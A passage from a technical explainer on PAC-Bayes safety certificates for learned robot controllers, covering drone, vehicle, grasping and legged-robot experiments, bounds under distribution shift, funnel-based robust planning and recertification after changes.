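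If the one controller selected from the 50 never failed in training, this form bounds its failure rate by 1.3% instead of 8.0%.

In general, the theorem bounds an average over controllers drawn from P, so it does not certify a single controller that a manufacturer draws once and installs in every robot. If the average failure rate under P is 5%, up to half of the draws could have a failure rate of 10%. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that a deterministic controller may be preferable where safety is critical, and suggest other bounds for such controllers, including some based on algorithmic stability.

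### Training by minimising the bound

The designer can compute everything on the right-hand side of the inequality, so Majumdar and colleagues train by minimising it. The first term favours controllers that do well in the training environments. The second penalises moving away from the prior, so a move is worthwhile only if it reduces the training cost by more than it increases the penalty.

For a finite list of controllers, the method simulates every controller in every training environment and then searches for the best probabilities P over the list. Once the value of the square root is fixed, the remaining problem is convex, so a standard solver finds its global optimum. The method repeats this for different values between 0 and 1 and keeps the best result.

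For controllers with continuous parameters, such as neural networks, P is a normal distribution with a separate mean and variance for each weight. At every step, the algorithm draws one set of weights, runs the controller with them in the training environments, and adjusts the means and variances to lower the bound. A cost that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute, such as how close the robot came to an obstacle.

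The certificate is still based on actual collisions. The average over P has no formula, so it is estimated from a large number of controllers drawn from P, and a small allowance is added for the estimation error.

The same theorem covers random gusts and sensor noise if the designer can simulate them. Their distribution is the same before and after training, so they add nothing to the divergence.

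### Guaranteed and measured results

The first test used a simulated ground vehicle that drove at 2.5 m/s among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. Its sensor measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in 20 directions, and the controller steered by a weighted sum of the inverse distances, so close obstacles had the most influence. The prior was uniform over 50 candidate sets of weights. Each run lasted five seconds and had a cost of 1 if the vehicle hit anything. Majumdar and colleagues estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 further environments.

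| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate (99% confidence) | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | at most 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | at most 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | at most 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | at most 9.6% | 8.3% |

The bound held in every case, and with 10,000 environments it was close to the measured rate. The measured rate hardly changed with more environments, so they mainly tightened the bound and did little to improve the controller. The guarantee is accurate, but a vehicle that crashes in 8% of five-second runs is far from safe.

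In a second version, the controller had ten freely adjustable weights instead of being chosen from 50 fixed candidates. After training in 100 environments, it collided in about 7.5% of new ones, but the guaranteed upper bound was 22.4%. It performed better than the earlier controller but had a weaker guarantee.

The next test was grasping. A network used a depth image of an object on a table to choose where and at what angle a simulated robot arm should grip it. The arm then closed its gripper and lifted without further feedback, unlike in driving, but the theorem applies to both tasks in the same way. After training on 2,000 objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and the arm lifted 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. A network of the same design that minimised only the training cost lifted 78.0% and had no guarantee.

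Majumdar and colleagues flew a small drone, the Parrot Swing, at 2 m/s among large cylinders in a netted area. They trained in 1,000 simulated environments, which gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. Twenty trials are too few to check the bound closely, since 18 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 68% to 99%.

The drone also had no obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor with 40 rays would have measured. The trials therefore tested the simulated dynamics against real flight, but not the effect of a real depth sensor's errors. The theorem applies to the real flights only if the real arena is like a draw from the simulated distribution.

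### A backup controller for unseen rooms

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues) applies the bound to robots that navigate through furnished rooms by camera. An environment includes the room, the starting position and the goal. Each run earns a reward between 0 and 1 for the task, or 0 if the robot collides at any point. Under the theorem, the average reward in new rooms is at least the average in the training rooms minus the same square root as before. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, this difference is a lower limit on the probability of reaching the goal without a collision.

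The first stage, Sim, produces the prior by training in a wide variety of simulated rooms, which do not have to resemble those where the robot will work. The second stage, Lab, uses N rooms drawn from the intended distribution to produce the posterior and its bound. In the third stage, Real, the robot enters new rooms from the same distribution.

To keep the divergence small, Hsu and colleagues freeze the networks after the first stage. Each network takes an extra input z, a short list of random numbers that influences which route the robot takes. Training in Sim rewards the robot for choosing visibly different routes for different values of z. The Lab stage changes only the distribution of z, which requires adjusting far fewer numbers than changing a whole network would.

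The robot has two controllers. One pursues the goal, and the other is a backup that only tries to avoid collisions. To decide between them, the robot estimates a safety value Q for the action a that the first controller proposes after observation o:

Q(o, a) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ max{ g(s), min Q(o′, a′) }.

Here g(s) measures danger in state s and is zero or more in a collision, such as the negative of the distance to the nearest obstacle. The minimum is over the possible next actions a′, after the next observation o′. Training gradually raises γ from 0.8 towards 1. In the limit, Q is the highest danger the robot will meet if it takes action a now and the safest actions afterwards. If g is the negative distance, a Q of −0.3 means the robot will stay at least 0.3 m away from every obstacle. If Q exceeds a chosen threshold, the backup controller takes over.

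Because g varies continuously, the robot can learn Q from near misses, whereas earlier methods learned only from whether a collision had happened. Hsu and colleagues report 4 to 77% fewer safety violations during training than with previous safe-learning methods, depending on the setting. They also report bounds about 40% better than those of earlier PAC-Bayes controllers.

Q is the output of a trained network, and errors in it can make the backup take over too late. The bound still holds because it comes from runs of the complete system, including runs in which the backup fails. By contrast, a single mistaken assumption about the labels can invalidate the invariance proofs for classifier-in-the-loop systems.

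Hsu and colleagues also ran their policies on a four-legged robot in real indoor spaces, and report that the policies generalised strongly. However, the Lab rooms were simulated too, so the theorem covers the real rooms only if they resemble draws from the simulated distribution. Training in real rooms would remove this gap, but Hsu and colleagues estimate that a reasonably tight bound needs at least a few hundred Lab environments.

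### When the distribution changes

None of these bounds applies unchanged when environments come from a distribution D′ other than D. For example, a drone certified on summer trails is not certified for winter trails. How much the bound worsens depends on how far D′ is from D.

One measure is the total variation distance t, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any set of environments. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the average cost under D′ exceeds the average under D by at most t. Suppose one in 20 of the new trails has snow, which never occurred in training, and the others are distributed as before. Then t is 0.05. For the controller that passed all 1,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.46% to 5.46%, and almost all of the new bound is due to the snow.

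Majumdar and colleagues measure the change by the divergence KL(D′‖D) and assume that it is at most some number B. They first find a bound c for D as before. The bound for D′ is then the largest c′ that satisfies

c′ ln(c′/c) + (1 − c′) ln((1 − c′)/(1 − c)) ≤ B.

The test changed only the cylinders' radius. All cylinders in one environment had the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 m. Thin cylinders were more common in training, while all radii were equally likely in the new distribution. The average radius differed by 0.11 m between the two distributions, and B was 0.0819. The table compares the resulting bounds with those for controllers trained directly on the new distribution.

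| Training environments | Bound for D′, trained on D | Bound for D′, trained on D′ | Measured on D′, trained on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6% | 17.0% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 13.8% | 8.0% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 9.6% | 8.0% |

A certificate from 500 environments drawn from the new distribution was better than one from 10,000 drawn from D, because more data from D cannot remove the allowance for the change in distribution. Using total variation gives a similar result. The total variation distance t between these two distributions is about 0.15, and adding it to the ordinary bound of 7.0% for 5,000 environments gives 22%.

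The controllers in the last column were trained to minimise the bound for D′. Majumdar and colleagues do not report how an ordinary controller trained on D performs on D′, so the experiment does not show whether this training reduced collisions or only supplied the certificate.

The assumption about B also excludes the changes that may worry a designer most. For example, if snow has probability zero under D and any positive probability under D′, then KL(D′‖D) is infinite and no finite B is large enough. The method does cover changes in how often familiar kinds of environment occur, and these changes can be large. With B = 0.0819, a kind of environment that had a probability of 0.1% in training can become about 30 times as common.

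To use either measure, the designer needs a bound on t or B. Finding one was easy in the test because the environments differed in a single number with a known distribution. It is harder for forest trails because nobody has a formula for their distribution.

### Worst-case wind, random obstacles

Some changes in the environment are easier to bound than to sample. In *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021) note that a PAC-Bayes guarantee for a drone trained in one wind profile does not hold in another, so they treat wind as a disturbance of limited size, as in robust control, and use a distribution only for the obstacles.

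The planner is a classifier-in-the-loop system. A network uses an observation to score each of a few manoeuvres. The system then runs the control law for the highest-scoring manoeuvre, which follows a planned path for a fixed time, after which the network chooses again.

Each manoeuvre has a funnel, which specifies a set of states for every moment of the manoeuvre. If the robot starts inside the funnel's inlet, it stays inside the funnel under every disturbance up to the stated limit. One manoeuvre can follow another if the outlet of the first funnel lies inside the inlet of the second. A chain of such funnels then contains the whole run.

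During training, the robot is penalised for a collision if any part of the funnel touches an obstacle, even if the undisturbed path would have missed it. The funnel contains every path the robot could take under the permitted disturbances, so its loss is at least as high as the loss on any of those paths. A PAC-Bayes bound on the average funnel loss therefore also bounds the average loss under the worst disturbance in each environment.

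Gurgen and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a five-lane highway and a drone course. The car was faster than all other traffic and chose between moving left, keeping its lane and moving right. The drone selected one of seven manoeuvres from a depth image of 50 × 50 pixels. They computed the bound for each planner from 4,000 training environments, at 99% confidence. To limit the divergence, they first trained a prior on separate environments and drew 40 networks from it. The posterior assigned probabilities only to those 40.

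| Planner | Bound on cost | Measured without disturbance | Measured with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, trained with funnels | 16.2% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Car, trained without funnels | 16.7% | 15.8% | 17.4% |
| Drone, trained with funnels | 19.7% | 15.7% | 19.0% |

Without funnels, the disturbance pushed the car's cost above its bound, which shows that a certificate for undisturbed driving can fail when the dynamics change. The costs stayed below the bounds with funnels, but the car's disturbances were random, so these measurements do not show how the worst disturbance would have affected its cost.

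The cost here is the share of planned manoeuvres (10 for the car and 14 for the drone) that the robot did not complete before a collision, not the collision rate. Gurgen and colleagues interpret the first bound as successful navigation of at least 83.77% of new environments. But if the car crashed during its tenth manoeuvre in every environment, the average cost would be 10%, which is below the bound. A guarantee on the collision rate requires a cost of 1 for every collision, whenever it happens.

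The funnel cost computed in training may also not apply to the chain of manoeuvres that a disturbed robot executes. The robot ends a manoeuvre in a slightly different place and receives a different observation, so the network may select a different next manoeuvre than it did in training.

Gurgen and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the observations remain similar because the funnels keep the robot near its planned path. But near a switching surface, similar observations can get different labels. To account for this, the designer would have to check that the network selects the same manoeuvre from every state in a funnel's outlet, or include the cost of every manoeuvre it might select.

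### Detecting an unfamiliar environment

A robot could also try to detect when its certificate no longer applies. According to Hsu and colleagues, a popular approach in visual navigation is to train a detector, often a neural network, that recognises novel surroundings and makes the robot act conservatively. A related approach estimates how uncertain the policy is about where to go. Hsu and colleagues object that these methods learn novelty and uncertainty purely from data, so they may need many examples and may themselves fail to generalise to unseen domains. For example, a detector trained to separate forests from deserts may classify a forest after a storm as familiar.

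The bound itself provides a simpler check for a change in the distribution, but it can detect one only after the robot has failed. Suppose the certificate limits the failure rate to 5%, and the robot fails in three of its first five new environments. If the certificate still applied, the probability of this would be at most about 0.1%, so the distribution has probably changed.

The theorem holds for any cost between 0 and 1, so the designer can use it to bound, for example, how often the drone passes within half a metre of a tree, instead of waiting for crashes. If close passes become much more frequent than the bound allows, the operator can stop the flights before a collision. Detecting the increase still takes several environments, and the method works only for changes that produce close passes first. If the camera does not register a fallen trunk, the drone may hit it without any earlier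 close passes.

A system that detects an unfamiliar environment also needs a safe way to respond. An emergency manoeuvre such as stopping or circling helps only if it works in that environment.

### Giving the environment as an input

If the robot can measure what has changed, the designer can supply that information to the learned model. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea for system identification (learning a model of the dynamics from recorded data). The experiment measures how well a model predicts the motion of a controlled robot, but does not test whether a controller is safe.

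The simulated robot moved on a plane under a known controller that pushed it towards a target. Each environment had three sticky patches with random centres, sizes and strengths, so friction depended on the robot's position. Meroi and colleagues trained two models on 60 recorded trajectories from 12 environments. Both received the starting state and an external signal added to the control. One also received the friction, taken from a terrain map, at the position it had just predicted.

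A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means no better than always predicting the trajectory's average. In six environments not used in training, the model with friction information scored 86.6% and the model without it scored 42.2%. Each model's score was almost the same in the training environments, at 87.0% and 42.4% respectively. Making the model without friction information 15 times larger didn't help, which suggests that it lacked information rather than capacity.

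The comparison favours the first model because the second received no input that could indicate which environment it was in. A model that also received the robot's measured positions could have partly inferred the friction from the robot's movements. The experiment also assumes an accurate map of every new terrain, and the new patches came from the same distribution as the old ones.

Meroi and colleagues prove that, for every terrain map, the learned model remains stable when it is connected to the known controller. They ensure this by letting the friction information change only the factors used to combine a set of stable signals, and by limiting the size of those factors. This stability does not guarantee that the robot is safe, because the robot could cross an unsafe region before settling at its target.

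In another experiment in the same paper, wear has increased a robot's drag, so the old model no longer fits. Meroi and colleagues centre a PAC-Bayes prior on the old model and learn from a few new trajectories. The prior is independent of the new data, as the theorem requires.

With only four new trajectories, ordinary training fitted the measurement noise and so scored 67.7%, compared with 86.6% for the old model without retraining. The PAC-Bayes version scored about 85% at every sample size. Ordinary training matched it at around eight trajectories and scored higher with larger samples.

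The bound in this experiment, at 90% confidence, covers a single model drawn from the posterior, so it avoids the problem of averaging over many draws. It became informative with four or more trajectories. However, it applies to an exact draw from the best posterior, which the group could only approximate, and they note that the certificate does not cover the approximation error.

Designers can apply the same idea to controllers by using the old posterior as a prior for the new distribution, much as Hsu and colleagues do when they move from Sim to Lab. Recertifying a fixed controller requires no prior. If it is tested in 90 independent environments from the new distribution without a failure, its failure rate can be bounded by 5% at 99% confidence. A 1% bound requires 459 such environments. For a drone in a new forest, someone has to supervise that many flights before the controller can be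 certified.
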